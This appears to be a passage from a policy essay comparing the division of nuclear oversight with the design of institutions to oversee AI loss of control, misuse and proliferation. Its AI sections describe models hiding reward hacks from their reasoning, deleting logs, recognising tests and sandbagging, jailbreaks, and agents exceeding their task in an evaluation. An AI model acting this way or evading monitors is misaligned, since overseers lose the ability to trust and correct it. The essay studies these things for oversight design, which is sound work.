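The IAEA had a reasonable case on cost and existing skills, but a new organization let states negotiate seats and votes afresh. The United States wanted a simple majority of the 51-member council, or 26 votes, to be enough for an on-site inspection. China wanted two-thirds, or 34. They settled on 30, the lowest number at which China felt sure that the United States and its allies could not order an inspection by themselves. Israel feared that its neighbors would keep it off the council forever, and negotiators wrote a formula for filling seats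 under which no state can be permanently excluded.

The IAEA could hardly have made such concessions, because it would have had to amend its statute. Its members adopted an amendment to enlarge the Board in 1999, but a quarter of a century later too few had ratified it for it to take effect. The most important advantage of a separate body seems to be the freedom to write new rules, although this is an inference from the treaty's terms, and the negotiators did not record it as a motive.

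### Why states kept physical protection

After the 1940s, governments never seriously considered letting an international body guard their nuclear sites. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own all dangerous nuclear plants and would presumably have had to protect them, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

One obstacle is sovereignty. Guards at a nuclear site carry weapons and depend on the local police, the army and the intelligence services. A foreign organization that commanded these guards would be using force on a state's territory.

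Safeguards and physical protection also guard against different people. Safeguards inspectors suspect the government itself, whereas physical protection is meant to stop thieves, which the government normally wants too. An outside inspector therefore adds less to physical protection, though one may still help if a government is careless or short of money.

Secrecy is the remaining obstacle, and it is harder to overcome in physical protection than elsewhere. Negotiators of the test ban also worried about secrets, because inspectors looking for signs of an explosion might see unrelated military equipment. They solved much of the problem with *managed access*, which lets the inspected state conceal sensitive things that have nothing to do with the treaty. Russia, for example, suggested shrouding some installations and closing particular buildings. The method works because inspectors can usually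 find craters or radioactive gas without seeing what is under the shroud. But inspectors of physical protection would have to examine the alarms, the guards' routes and the weak points in the fence, so hiding these would leave little to inspect.

In 2001, experts from many governments discussed strengthening the convention on the physical protection of nuclear material. They recommended against compulsory reports, peer review and international oversight, and the resulting amendment left all three out. Governments can also use secrecy to justify too much, since one that guards its material badly has its own reasons for keeping outsiders away.

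### The breakup of the US Atomic Energy Commission

The United States split its nuclear authority differently. From 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission ran the country's nuclear weapons production. In 1954 Congress also made it responsible for both encouraging private companies to build nuclear power plants and regulating the safety of those plants.

Critics thought the combination made the Commission too lenient. Its leaders wanted nuclear power to grow, and a strict safety decision could delay or cancel a reactor. In 1971 a federal court found that the Commission had not properly applied a new environmental law to its licensing. In hearings that began the next year, experts from its own laboratories questioned whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work as well as the Commission assumed.

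Congress abolished the Commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and inspecting civilian plants, while research and weapons production went to an energy agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The conflict of interest was a central reason for the change, but the 1973 oil crisis also contributed, because the government wanted one agency to develop all kinds of energy, not just nuclear.

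This case, often cited in favor of separate institutions, is a good argument for separating promotion from regulation. It does not support separate regulators for different nuclear risks, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was given responsibility for safety, physical protection and the accounting of nuclear material at civilian sites together, and it still has all three.

After the Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional outlook had survived the split at the new regulator, where much of the staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission. The weapons sites kept the old arrangement and never got an independent regulator for security. When the three activists broke into the Y-12 complex in 2012, the Department of Energy both owned it and oversaw its security. That one break-in can't prove that an outside regulator would have done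 better.

The IAEA still combines promotion with control. Its statute requires it to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to make sure that its assistance is not used for military purposes. States have accepted this arrangement for seven decades, partly because many developing countries joined for the assistance and tolerate the inspections.

### How much efficiency explains

The history gives only modest support to the idea that nuclear tasks went to different bodies because they required different skills. Specialists in earthquakes and specialists in plutonium chemistry do have different skills, but the IAEA already houses safeguards inspectors, reactor engineers and medical physicists, and it could have hired seismologists.

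Political reasons mattered more. Membership was important for the test ban because the states whose cooperation the treaty most needed wanted a council whose rules they had helped to write. States kept physical protection under national control for reasons of sovereignty and secrecy. In the United States, the main worry was a conflict of interest within one agency.

Timing also decided much of how the tasks were split. When diplomats drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA had been inspecting nuclear exports for about a decade, and the treaty gave it the same job on a much larger scale. The suppliers' group formed when exporting countries wanted common rules immediately, without waiting for a treaty that importers would have to accept.

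Two tasks that need different skills can still share an institution with two departments. But reorganizing an institution won't help if states refuse to join the same treaty or to show inspectors the same secrets. Anyone who cites the nuclear division as a model for AI therefore has to show that AI faces the same political obstacle.

### Japan's single regulator

Japan merged its nuclear regulatory tasks after the Fukushima disaster. Several authorities had shared the job of regulating safety and security, which made their demands hard to reconcile. In September 2012 the country created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) to oversee safety, physical protection and safeguards, known together as the *3S*.

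Oku, an official in the NRA's security division, reports in *Approach for Harmony of 3S (Safety, Security and Safeguards) in Japan* that measures taken for one of the three purposes still interfered with another, and gives five examples.

| Measure | Purpose | Unwanted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mortar over the ground at the edge of a protected area | Safety (fire prevention) | Made the security barrier easier to climb |
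| A stronger control-room door to delay intruders | Physical protection | Affected radiation shielding and earthquake resistance |
| Reinforcement of a building against earthquakes | Safety | Blocked part of a safeguards camera's view |
| A ban on releasing images that show security arrangements | Physical protection | Kept an operator from handing over a photograph an IAEA inspector had taken |
| A monitoring device for inspectors | Safeguards | Caused a fire in 2015 that affected the facility's safety |

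Most of these conflicts come from the buildings and equipment. A control-room door has to stop intruders, block radiation and survive an earthquake, whichever agency approves it. Merging the regulators cannot remove such conflicts, but it can make it more likely that somebody notices them before the door is installed.

Even that advantage depended on how the NRA organized itself, and the old boundaries between its three tasks remained after the merger. One part of the authority reviewed reactor designs for safety, and a separate division approved security plans. Safety inspectors worked from regional offices near the plants, while security inspectors worked from headquarters. The NRA also had no set procedure for checking whether a safeguards device might endanger a plant, and the 2015 fire exposed that gap.

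A review team organized by the IAEA pointed to the problem in January 2016, when it raised the need for a way to manage safety and security regulation together. The NRA's main remedies came from 2018 to 2020:

- **Shared applications.** When an operator asks permission for a change, the division that handles the request informs the others and tries to remove conflicts before approval.
- **Background checks.** In April 2018 the NRA began checking the trustworthiness of its own staff, which helps it control who sees security secrets. It was also considering checks on inspectors in the regional offices, because secrecy could otherwise stop colleagues from sharing what they needed to know.
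- **Joint inspections.** Safety and security inspections became a single system, on trial from October 2018 and planned for full use from April 2020. All inspectors now have the same title, but they still qualify separately in safety or security.
- **Warnings across fields.** A safety inspector who sees something that looks bad for security or safeguards contacts the responsible division directly, for instance by telephone. Staff also take courses in the fields they do not regulate.

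The NRA did not merge everything. An outside agency continued to carry out safeguards inspections, which the new system did not affect. The separate inspector qualifications also make sense, because an engineer who understands cooling pumps may know little about keeping out intruders.

The NRA also asked operators how they handle such conflicts. Large operators, such as reactor companies, usually have other departments check a design before work starts, although some had left the decision to the design team alone and were correcting this. Universities and other small operators often need no formal procedure because the same few people handle several of the tasks. Good coordination may therefore depend as much on an operator's size as on its formal structure.

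An incident in September 2020 tested the reformed system. An employee at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear power plant by capacity, used a colleague's identity card to enter the control room. The operator told the NRA's staff the next day, but the staff did not tell the commissioners who head the authority until January 2021. In the meantime the commissioners approved the operator's safety rules for the plant without knowing about the security breach, even though their own institution had that information.

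In April 2021, after also learning of faulty intrusion detectors at the plant, the NRA, a combined regulator, prohibited the operator from moving nuclear fuel there. This kept the plant from restarting until the NRA lifted the order in December 2023. A regulator responsible for security alone could impose such a penalty only if the law gave it power over the plant's operation.

### Britain's gradual merger

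Britain merged the same three tasks in stages, without a disaster prompting it. Its nuclear safety inspectors had belonged to the Health and Safety Executive, the general workplace safety regulator, since the 1970s. In 2007 the government moved the offices for civil nuclear security and safeguards from the trade ministry to the Executive. The combined unit became the Office for Nuclear Regulation in 2011 and gained independent legal status in 2014.

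The merger changed little for safeguards at first. Inspectors from Euratom, the European atomic energy community, still did most of the checking in Britain, and the small British office mainly helped with their work and the IAEA's. After Britain left Euratom, the Office for Nuclear Regulation had to run a national system of nuclear accounting from January 2021, so it recruited and trained its own inspectors. Because the Office already knew the sites and had legal staff, the government could give it the new work instead of founding another agency under a tight deadline.

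The Office for Nuclear Regulation has also enforced both safety and security rules against the same operator. Sellafield Ltd, which runs Britain's largest nuclear site, was fined £380,000 in 2019 after a worker was exposed to plutonium, and £332,500 in 2024 for cybersecurity failures. The prosecutions show that the regulator still enforced security rules after the merger, but not that two separate regulators would have missed either offense.

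### Two inspectorates in Iraq

In Iraq in the 1990s, by contrast, two institutions with separate mandates worked side by side. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council gave the nuclear work to the IAEA and the rest to a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). UNSCOM also helped the IAEA with transport and intelligence, and could name undeclared sites for the agency to inspect.

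Joint teams produced results quickly. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying uranium enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September a team in Baghdad found documents about the weapons program. Iraqi forces surrounded the team in a parking lot for four days before letting it leave with the documents. By early 1994 the IAEA had removed all known weapons-usable nuclear material from the country.

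The IAEA and UNSCOM did not always get along. The IAEA was used to working with the governments it inspects, while UNSCOM borrowed many experts from national governments and expected to be deceived. Some American officials wanted UNSCOM to take over the nuclear work as well. But the IAEA knew more about nuclear material and how to account for it, while UNSCOM had aircraft and better access to intelligence.

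Separate mandates proved useful when UNSCOM's reputation collapsed, because some nuclear oversight in Iraq survived. Inspectors left the country in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and press reports then revealed that the United States had used the Commission's work for spying. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM a year later. The IAEA kept its nuclear mandate, and in January 2000 its inspectors returned to verify Iraq's declared nuclear material under the ordinary safeguards agreement. These visits were much narrower than the earlier searches, but chemical and biological inspectors did not return at all until November 2002.

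Copying the arrangement based on these results would be risky. Iraq had just lost a war and was under severe sanctions, and the inspectors had the Security Council's backing, which few inspectors have. The IAEA's present difficulties in Iran show that a safeguards agreement achieves much less when a state can keep inspectors out.

Johnson reports that the discoveries in Iraq persuaded most states to give the OPCW the right to inspect undeclared sites at short notice, and that inspectors' treatment there led negotiators to include diplomatic protections in the test ban. Lewis concluded that inspectors on joint teams should train together often, because a group of strangers performs badly under pressure.

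### The weight these cases can bear

The evidence is hard to interpret, mainly because each reform changed several things at once. Japan merged the three tasks, but it also removed safety regulation from the ministry that promoted nuclear power and introduced much stricter safety rules. If Japanese plants are safer today, the merger may have contributed a great deal or nothing, because no one can observe how safe they would be if Japan had adopted the new rules but kept separate regulators.

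Counting conflicts between the tasks would not settle the question either. Oku gives five examples but no figures for the years before 2012. Even if the NRA had recorded more conflicts after the merger, that could be because its staff had become better at noticing them.

Serious accidents and thefts are too rare to show much about whether a merger worked. Suppose a country averages one serious nuclear incident every 30 years. The chance of a decade without one is about 72% at that rate and 85% if a merger halves it. Ten years without an incident would therefore be only weak evidence that the merger had reduced the risk.

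A few cases can still disprove sweeping claims. Japan and Britain show that one regulator can handle safety, security and safeguards, so differences in expertise do not make a merger impossible. The Kashiwazaki-Kariwa incident shows that a merger does not guarantee that the right people share information. Iraq shows that two institutions can inspect the same country together, at least when a strong authority above them insists on it.

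## What overseeing each AI risk requires

Governments divided nuclear oversight mainly for political reasons. Whether AI presents the same obstacles depends on what an overseer of each risk would have to see, whose secrets it would need and what orders it would give. An overseer of loss of control has to see how developers train their models and use them internally. An overseer of misuse has to see what users do and needs intelligence about hostile groups. An overseer of proliferation has to track chips, read data-center records and check how well developers guard model weights.

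### Loss of control

Developers usually run their newest models internally before releasing them, often as agents with wide access to the company's code and computers. A model could evade instructions during this internal use, long before any customer used it, so an overseer that examined only released products might discover the problem too late.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses *monitorability* to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Much of the evidence comes from reasoning traces (the text a model writes as it works through a problem), logs of the commands it runs, and telemetry (measurements that computers record automatically). Rein observes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (2026) that recent incidents left a lot of this evidence because current systems still seem fairly bad at concealing what they do.

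These records show what a system did but often not why. To find out why, an overseer has to examine how the system was trained. Developers shape much of an agent's behavior through reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts tasks, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) argues that addressing the root cause of misaligned traits requires identifying the training pressures that make them more common, and it proposes a way to measure those pressures. An overseer would therefore want access to the scoring rules and to versions of the model saved at different stages of training.

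The AI system itself may hide or destroy evidence. An agent with permission to administer a server might be able to delete the log of its own actions there. Rein recommends treating everything a potentially hostile system writes as untrusted, and protecting the tools that record its behavior as carefully as any other critical security system. An inspector would have to find out who or what could alter a log before relying on it. The problem is likely to get worse, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

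Developers have their own reasons to withhold evidence, some of them legitimate. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, with a review by METR, the nonprofit evaluator where Rein works, but redacted some of the text. An overseer with a legal right to the full version would have to keep the company's trade secrets confidential. Its staff would need the company's trust, or a law that made trust unnecessary, more than access to state secrets.

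Inspectors would also need unusual skills. Some would have to understand AI training well enough to notice a badly designed scoring rule, and most people with that knowledge work for the companies being inspected. Others would have to know how to investigate computer intrusions, because an AI agent that hides its actions leaves much the same traces as a human intruder.

The time to react can be very short. In one OpenAI case that Rein cites, the company's monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing its behavior three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. An outside agency that had to hear about the case, assemble its experts and issue an order would probably have taken even longer. It could do more by deciding in advance when a company must stop a run and holding drills to check that the company can. It should also have the power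 to halt training, cut off an agent's access, forbid internal use of a model and require the company to preserve its logs.

### What only training records reveal

An incident at Google shows why access to the finished model is not enough. During reinforcement learning, a model may find a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task, for example by changing the tests that check its code. Researchers call this *reward hacking* and look for it partly by reading the model's reasoning, which often describes the shortcut openly.

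Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026; results quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the pressure against reward hacking also acted on the model's written reasoning. During training, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

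A rough calculation shows how misleading this could be. Suppose the model initially reward-hacked 100 times in a set of tasks, and the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Someone who counted only the hacks the model mentioned would report a drop of about 10%, even though total hacks had risen by a quarter and the hacks it didn't mention had quadrupled.

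An outsider with only the final model would notice that it seldom mentioned hacking, but could not tell whether it had stopped taking shortcuts or only stopped writing about them. Google could tell because it knew what the training had penalized and could compare the model's behavior early and late in training. It also had a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

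The run was small, and the effect could be stronger or weaker in a large production model. Outsiders can also catch some reward hacks by examining the solutions, at least where someone can check the answer. But they could not have found the cause without Google's training records.

### Misuse

Misuse oversight focuses largely on people. The evidence inside a company consists of accounts, payments and conversations. Evidence outside it includes victims' complaints, computers seized by police and intelligence on hostile groups.

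A single conversation often doesn't show whether a user means harm. A request to find a weakness in a hospital's software might come from the hospital's own security staff or from an extortionist. Developers increasingly decide what to allow based on who is asking. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports that Google gives selected security specialists a version of the model without its usual limits on hacking assistance. OpenAI refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers risky and monitors more of their activity.

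Refusals alone are not enough. In OpenAI's tests with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's protections, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made 20 attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 83%. Real attempts are not independent, and a company may close the account long before the twentieth. For these reasons, the overseer has to look at a user's conduct over time.

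#### Why threat intelligence matters

Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, and 100 of them involve people planning serious harm. An automatic detector catches 95% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless ones. Each day it will flag 95 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged conversations is dangerous.

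Now suppose an intelligence service knows which payment cards and internet addresses certain groups use, and this narrows the search to 10,000 conversations, 50 of them dangerous. The same detector will produce about 48 correct flags and 10 false ones, which a small team can investigate in a day. But the narrower search leaves out the other 50 dangerous conversations, which are by people unknown to the service.

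Users who mean harm use false names and stolen accounts. They can also divide a task among several companies' models, so that no company sees enough of it to become suspicious. An overseer with records from all of them could recognize the whole task, but it would also hold a lot of private information about innocent people. Laws on privacy and searches would rightly limit what it could collect. Logs of the AI agents a company uses internally raise fewer of these problems.

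If the developer itself intends the harm, its user records may be incomplete or false. The overseer then has to depend on whistleblowers, intelligence and ordinary police work.

Investigators of misuse need security clearances, both to receive intelligence and to judge some of a model's answers. For example, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) discusses a terrorist group that uses AI to help make chemical weapons. An evaluator may need classified information about such weapons to decide whether a model's instructions would work. A specialist in AI training normally doesn't have a clearance or know enough chemistry to do this.

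The right speed of response varies more with misuse than with a runaway agent. A company can suspend an account in seconds, but police might prefer to watch a suspect for weeks to identify accomplices. An overseer can require the company to close accounts, preserve records and strengthen its misuse protections, but arresting a user takes police and courts. With open-weight models there may be no company account to close and no conversation log outside the user's own computer.

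### Proliferation

An overseer of proliferation can count physical objects. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, reports Sastry and colleagues' argument that advanced chips offer more leverage than data or algorithms because they are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain. Inspectors could track chips from the factory to the data center and check later whether they were still there.

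How many chips matter? The US threshold of 2023 was 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a common chip at the time, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the format used for training. If a training run achieves 40% of this for 90 days, one chip performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations:

Chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000

With their servers and cooling, these chips draw roughly 45 megawatts. A site that size is hard to hide from anyone with electricity records or satellite images. But chips five times as fast would reduce the number needed to about 6,400, and better training methods could reduce it further. The IAEA's 8 kg threshold for plutonium doesn't have this problem, because the physics behind it doesn't change.

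Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. A model whose weights occupy one terabyte fits in the memory of 13 H100s, so two ordinary eight-chip servers would be enough for at least one copy. Counting chips can help to detect a large training run, but it is nearly useless for finding a thief who runs a stolen model on 16 chips.

A company that cannot legally buy chips may be able to rent them in another country over the internet, so an overseer also needs data-center records that show who rented which chips and for how long. But smugglers and forbidden customers can hide behind shell companies, and a customer may split a large job among several providers. A government that runs its own secret program can also order the data center to falsify its records.

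For weight security, the overseer instead checks who can access the weights, how the company supervises those people and how quickly data can leave the building. At 10 gigabits per second, someone could copy one terabyte in about 13 minutes. If the company limits all outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes more than nine days. Like a vault door at a nuclear site, the limit gives guards time to respond.

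Those who steal an AI company's model weights may include foreign intelligence services and the company's own employees. A thief copies the weights and leaves the originals in place, so nobody will discover the theft by checking whether anything is missing. The company might also keep quiet about a theft to avoid embarrassment.

Chip inspectors need to know about customs, export licensing, company ownership and data centers. People who test how well model weights are protected need skills in computer security and counterintelligence, and security clearances to learn how foreign spies operate. Overseeing chips usually takes weeks or months, as shipments move and data centers are built, whereas the response to a theft of weights has to start within minutes. Orders can stop an export, close an account for rented computing power or forbid further training until security improves, but they cannot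 recover weights that have become public.

### The three risks compared

| | Loss of control | Misuse | Proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to observe | Training and internal use of models | Users' activity and hostile groups' plans | Chip flows, data-center use and security of weights |
| Where the evidence lies | Scoring rules, saved versions, reasoning traces and agent logs | Accounts, conversations, victims' reports and intelligence | Sales and customs records, rental and power records, access logs |
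| Who may hide it | The AI system; the developer | Users; sometimes the developer or a state | Smugglers, customers, thieves and states; sometimes the developer |
| Main skills | Machine learning and intrusion analysis | Investigation, intelligence, and chemical, biological or cyber expertise | Customs, accounting, computer security and counterintelligence |
| Access and clearances | Trade secrets; state secrets in some cases | State secrets and private data | Trade secrets for chips; state secrets for threats to weights |
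| Time to act | Minutes to hours | Seconds to suspend an account; weeks or months for a case | Weeks to months for chips; minutes for a theft of weights |
| Useful orders | Halt training, cut off agents, preserve logs | Close accounts, strengthen protections, search and arrest | Refuse exports, seize chips, require better security |

Of the three risks, proliferation requires the most varied oversight. Overseers can share chip counts widely, even with other countries, but must limit reports on how to steal a company's weights to very few people. An institution responsible for all proliferation would need to restrict what some of its departments share with each other.

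### One test that bears on all three risks

In December 2026 AISI published a hacking test that provides evidence about every column of the table. It uses *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks in which a model has to plan and carry out an attack. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes the newest range, Zero Energy, as a test of whether models can find their own way into a company network that has had a security design review. Earlier ranges contained a weakness that the designers had planted.

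Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on this range, which is strong evidence of a high success rate despite the small sample. If its true rate were below about 78%, the chance of this result would be less than 5%. The models had no human help, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that they found routes its staff had not intentionally put in the range.

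The test had important limits. No security team monitored or defended the network, which was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had planned. They had no passwords, but in effect they started with an attacker's foothold. AISI had also switched off the models' protections against hacking requests, so the public versions would not perform the same way.

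The result shows how much preventing misuse depends on those protections. A criminal who got around them, or obtained the more permissive version that OpenAI reserves for approved security users, would have a very capable attack tool for a few hundred dollars. The overseer would next want to know how often jailbreaks succeed and how OpenAI vets its users. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told The Guardian it launched the model with tighter protections and extra vetting.

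The setup error matters much less for loss of control, because an agent that works for its developer is already inside the developer's network, so starting with a foothold is fairly realistic. An agent that can take over a hardened network might also be able to break out of the environment its developer keeps it in. The test doesn't show that it would try, because AISI told the models to attack. To judge that, the overseer would need evidence of how the model behaves when nobody has asked it to hack anything.

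Testing the model without protections also helps assess the risk of proliferation, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters and try to train out its refusals. AISI's test conditions are therefore closer to a thief's situation than to an ordinary customer's. A model that passes the test needs much stronger security around its weights than one that fails.

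OpenAI had already treated a single finding as relevant to more than one risk. Under its rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. When early tests of Astra could not rule this out, the company expanded its testing of both its misuse protections and its security controls.

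#### How far shared testing goes

Testing once and sharing the results with everyone who needs them avoids duplicate work. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its Zero Energy range, with help from a private security firm and a design review by the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency. If three institutions each built such a range, they would together spend three times as much and compete for the same few specialists.

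The agencies might also struggle to keep up with advances in AI. AISI reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier 32-step cyber range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February estimate that the length of hacking tasks, in human expert time, that models can complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At this rate, it grows nearly sixfold in a year, so a new test can become too easy while three agencies are still negotiating how to use it.

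Testing for misuse may also require people who understand misalignment. A model could detect that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, making it appear safer than it is. A chemist could check the model's answers but probably couldn't tell whether it was holding back. Google's report discusses deliberate underperformance in its chapter on chemical and biological misuse, and covers loss of control in a separate chapter.

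Tests of dangerous capabilities can themselves cause harm. In an AISI hacking evaluation, agents with internet access took actions against real people that their task did not allow. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk tests until it had restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. AISI was testing what the agents could do to a network, but it also had to keep them under control. Every additional laboratory that runs such tests needs the same precautions.

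Some capability tests are more useful for assessing one risk than the other. xAI points out that a terrorist seeking chemical weapons needs a model with advanced scientific knowledge, while a rogue AI that steals its own weights would need to manipulate people and hack systems. A chemistry test is therefore much more useful for assessing misuse than loss of control. Hacking tests are more relevant to both. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for hacking tests and for simplified self-replication tasks, so one institute can run both kinds of test.

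Much of the other evidence should probably stay separate. A training specialist rarely needs to read customers' conversations, and a customs officer doesn't need a model's scoring rules. Putting all these records in one place would create a very attractive target for spies. A joint testing laboratory could share its results and leave user files, training records and chip inventories with the officials who need them.

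### Matching AI risks with nuclear tasks

Nuclear safeguards most resemble the control of chips. In both cases, inspectors compare an owner's declarations with what they find on site. Chips are individual objects that can carry serial numbers, so counting them is more like counting fuel assemblies at a power reactor than measuring plutonium in a reprocessing plant, where a 1% measurement error can hide a theft. But hidden chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they give off no radiation, as Hatz notes in discussing Sastry and colleagues. Inspectors can swab a wall for traces of nuclear material, but they cannot learn that way whether someone trained a model in the room.

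Guarding model weights is similar to physical protection, and the secrecy that helped keep physical protection under national control is also an obstacle to international inspection of AI. Few governments would let a foreign inspector examine the defenses of their leading AI company, especially if the inspector's home country had a competitor.

Loss of control is more like reactor safety, where the regulator can step in at any stage of a plant's life. Hatz describes a proposal by Wasil and colleagues to apply the nuclear principle of "affirmative safety" to AI. The developer would have to show that certain risks stay below a set limit, and the regulator would not have to prove that the system was dangerous. Other works in Hatz's review recommend oversight during development, testing and deployment, and several propose a single external body with a clear mandate for audits or incident response.

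Nuclear test-ban monitoring is a weaker match for overseeing misalignment, because a model that quietly disobeys its developer inside a data center produces no signal that distant stations could record. Outside monitoring might help after an agent escapes, for example if several companies notice the same unusual intrusions, but by then the overseer has missed the best time to intervene.

However, the reactor comparison fails in one important respect. A reactor's operator may clean up before an inspection or falsify the maintenance records, but a cooling pump works the same whether or not an inspector is present. An AI system may be able to tell when it is being inspected. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that agents can learn to respect safety rules in settings where they recognize alignment training and not in others.

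A model might behave well whenever it recognizes a test and break a rule in 2% of all other cases. If it recognizes 95% of tests, an evaluator who runs 1,000 of them will catch it about once, among the 50 it did not recognize. The evaluator would then estimate a violation rate of 0.1%, one-twentieth of the true rate in normal use. Running ten times as many tests would reduce the random error in this estimate but would not bring it closer to 2%. The overseer would have to make the tests harder to recognize or examine records of ordinary use, which is another reason to look inside the company.

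No nuclear task matches misuse as closely. Vetting the people who receive a less restricted model is somewhat like licensing a nuclear export, because officials look at the buyer and the stated purpose. But an export office handles a limited number of large orders, while overseeing AI misuse involves millions of users who can change their purpose from one conversation to the next. Catching those who cause harm is mostly police and intelligence work.

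### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Many critics think AI and nuclear technology are too different for the comparison to be useful, partly because people can copy software. If 8 kg of plutonium leaves a storeroom, the storeroom has 8 kg less, and all of safeguards accounting depends on this. Someone can copy a model's weights to a thousand places without removing the original. Hatz acknowledges that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel and might undermine controls on chips, since someone who downloads a finished model does not need the hardware to train it.

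Private companies also develop most advanced AI, while governments controlled nuclear technology in its early years. This is less of an obstacle to domestic oversight than to international oversight. Companies own many American nuclear power plants, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still licenses and inspects them. But a government can promise foreign inspectors only what it has the legal power to obtain, so it might need a domestic law on access to training records before it could sign a treaty about them.

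The objection I would expect to cause inspectors the most daily trouble does not concern ownership at all.

AI is a general-purpose technology, so the same chips can train a weather model or a hacking agent, and counting them does not reveal which. Highly enriched uranium, by contrast, has few civilian uses, so an unexplained stock of it is suspicious. Hatz cites Hickey's proposal to develop technical ways to tell permitted AI systems from restricted ones, which would make an agreement easier to verify. Baker, also in the review, is more hopeful than most and argues that verification could become about as manageable as in past nuclear agreements if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods early.

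Critics add that AI changes faster than institutions can respond and that there is no agreement about its dangers like the one about nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima.

Hatz accepts most of these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful. Nuclear history supplies concepts for describing rivalry between states, and it shows that governments have seriously discussed very ambitious forms of international control. One warning from that history is that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 partly because it seemed designed to preserve the US lead. An AI agreement that locked in one country's advantage could be rejected for the same reason. In Hatz's view, it is also useful to learn that a nuclear method would fail for AI.

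The reply is a convincing defense of studying nuclear history, but it gives much less support for copying a nuclear institution. Hatz says that transferring a policy directly would require a closer similarity than these other uses do. Model weights, unlike plutonium, can be copied, so inspectors cannot keep accounts of them. An AI version of safeguards would have to count chips instead, and security for the weights would have to prevent the first theft, because stolen weights may be impossible to recover.

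## What specialized institutions do better

One institution can employ all the specialists that the three AI risks require, so anyone arguing for separate institutions has to identify a problem with giving all the tasks to one. Economists who study firms and government agencies have described several such problems. Staff may neglect work whose results can't be measured, outsiders may be unable to tell what an agency is trying to do, and the industry may find a single regulator easier to win over. Nuclear history shows that a broad institution may also fail to get the secret information or the members it needs.

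### Attention to work that nobody can count

An office that oversees misuse can count closed accounts and cases passed to the police. Success is harder to measure for an office that works to prevent loss of control, because a year without a catastrophe may be due to its work or to luck. It can count small deviations by AI agents, but the count is a poor indicator of how close a catastrophe is.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied what happens when one person does some work that is easy to measure and some that isn't. In one of their examples, teachers who are paid according to test scores may spend less time on curiosity and clear writing, which the tests don't measure.

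In the AI version, an official puts effort t₁ into misuse incidents and t₂ into preventing loss of control. The employer sees only a noisy count that rises with t₁, and pays a bonus of α per unit. Effort has a personal cost C(t₁, t₂), but the official likes the work enough to do some without a bonus.

1. The official chooses the efforts that maximize αt₁ − C. At that point a little more misuse work costs the official exactly the bonus (C₁ = α), and a little more control work costs nothing on balance (C₂ = 0). The subscripts mark the task whose effort increases.
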